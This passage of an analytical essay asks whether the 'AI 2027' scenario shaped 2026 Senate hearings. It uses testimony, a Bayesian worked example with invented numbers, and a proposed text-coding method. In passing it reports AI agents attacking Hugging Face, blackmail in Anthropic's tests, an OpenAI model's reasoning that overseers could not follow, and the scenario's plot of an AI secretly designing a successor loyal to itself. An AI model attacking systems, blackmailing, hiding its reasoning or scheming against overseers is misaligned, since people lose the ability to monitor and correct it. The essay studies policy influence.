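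The best evidence for some influence is that Kokotajlo testified on 30 September before a Senate subcommittee chaired by Hawley. In his spoken testimony, published in *Senate Testimony Sept 2026* (Kokotajlo, 2026), he never mentions *AI 2027*. He starts with the roughly one thousand agents that attacked the website Hugging Face and warns that companies that automate AI research will have groups hundreds of times larger. People would then be like a board of directors, relying on AIs to explain what the other AIs were doing. This is close to the plot of *AI 2027* up to the arrival of Agent-4, but he presents it as an argument and uses a real incident instead of the story.

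The subcommittee may have invited him because of the scenario, or because he was a former OpenAI employee who had publicly accused the company of behaving irresponsibly. The other witnesses included two people who test AI models for dangerous behaviour, a law professor and an industrial security executive, so the senators evidently wanted expertise on the incidents. *Senate Hearing Weighs Threats From Unrestrained AI Agents After OpenAI Hack* (Liu, 2026) calls the Hugging Face breach the hearing's central example. Hawley's preferred remedy was to make companies pay for damage their AIs cause, which the AI Futures Project had used as an example of a policy that fails in *AI 2027*.

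#### A worked update

Bayes' rule gives a way to combine these clues. Call the claim A: *AI 2027* made Congress's turn to AGI happen sooner or made it noticeably bigger. The rival, B, is that the turn would have been about as large and come at about the same time without the scenario. The rule is:

odds after the evidence = odds before × (chance of the evidence if A ÷ chance of the evidence if B)

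The numbers below are invented to show how the method works.

| Evidence | Chance if A | Chance if B | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody named *AI 2027* at the June 2025 hearing | 40% | 90% | 4/9 |
| In September 2026, lawmakers cited insiders' warnings and escaped agents | 50% | 80% | 5/8 |
| A Senate subcommittee invited Kokotajlo | 60% | 30% | 2 |

Starting from even odds, the result is:

1 × 4/9 × 5/8 × 2 = 5/9

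Odds of 5 to 9 are a probability of 5 ÷ 14, or about 36%, so the evidence counts slightly against the claim. Someone who started out thinking the claim was 10% likely would end at about 6%.

The calculation may count the same fact twice. If politicians prefer citing real events to citing forecasts, then once we know how they behaved in 2025, we would expect their behaviour in 2026 under either explanation. Dropping the second row raises the 36% to 47%. Fairfield and Charman stress this kind of dependence and warn that putting numbers on such judgements is partly arbitrary. The main benefit of the calculation is that two people who disagree can find out which row they disagree about.

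Finding a smoking gun would shift the probability far more than any of these clues. Suppose researchers searched the subcommittee's files for a memo that proposed the hearing because of *AI 2027*. Most staff decisions leave no such record, so say they had a 10% chance of finding one if A is true and a 0.2% chance if B is true. Finding it would multiply the odds by 50 and raise the probability from 36% to about 97%. Not finding it would lower the probability only to about 33%. Fairfield and Charman would want a likelihood ratio of around 1,000 before calling the evidence decisive.

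### Indirect routes

*AI 2027* could have influenced Congress through people who never mentioned it, and a search for the title would not find that influence. A staffer might have used it to write a question, a journalist might have borrowed its account of automated research, or an AI company employee might have read it and later spoken out, as Coxon did.

One exchange at the September 2026 hearing shows how hard such influence is to trace. Senator Ruben Gallego asked how long it would be before AI systems communicated in ways that people couldn't follow. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs Apollo Research, answered, "Minus 12 months," because researchers had already seen an OpenAI model produce reasoning that they couldn't fully understand. Unreadable reasoning is central to the plot of *AI 2027*, so Gallego or his staff could have learned about the problem there. But they could also have learned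 about it from Hobbhahn, who had recommended keeping models' reasoning open to inspection, or from the companies' researchers, who had been warning about it since before the scenario came out.

The same is true of *A Congressional Joint Select Committee on AI Is the Best Chance for Action*, which the Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, published after the midterms. The article asks Congress to address the danger of automated AI research, which drives the plot of *AI 2027*. By the time it appeared, Anthropic had been warning publicly about this danger for months.

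Text analysis could test for indirect influence more systematically. *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI* (2026) provides a possible starting point from before the scenario. Its author studied six Senate hearings from 2023 and 2024, with 21 witnesses and 15 hours of testimony, and sorted short passages by theme instead of counting words. Researchers could do the same for later hearings:

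1. List ideas and phrases that were rare before April 2025 and prominent in *AI 2027*, such as a company keeping its best model for internal research or an AI secretly designing its successor to be loyal to itself.
2. Make similar lists for the rival sources, including blackmail from Anthropic's tests and "swarm" from the Hugging Face breach.
3. Have people code the passages without knowing their dates, and keep lawmakers' remarks separate from witnesses', because a senator may just be repeating what a witness said.
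4. Check whether each idea appeared first in the scenario, then in the press, and only later in Congress.

A rise in policy attention after April 2025 wouldn't be enough to establish its cause. In a study described in *Method, Mind, and Morality* (2026), Fast and Horvitz analysed 30 years of *New York Times* coverage and found growing concern about losing control of AI. Researchers would therefore have to compare any later rise with this older trend. They would also have to exclude the word "superintelligence" from their analysis, because Trump's renaming of AI has made the word useless for this purpose.

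Several distinctive details appearing together would be more convincing evidence of a source than any single phrase. If a senator who had never discussed AI asked about a stolen model, a leaked memo and an oversight committee in one speech, *AI 2027* would be the obvious source. The quickest way to trace most questions, though, would be to ask the staffers who wrote them. Dunn named Clark's newsletter as his source in June 2025, so asking was unnecessary.
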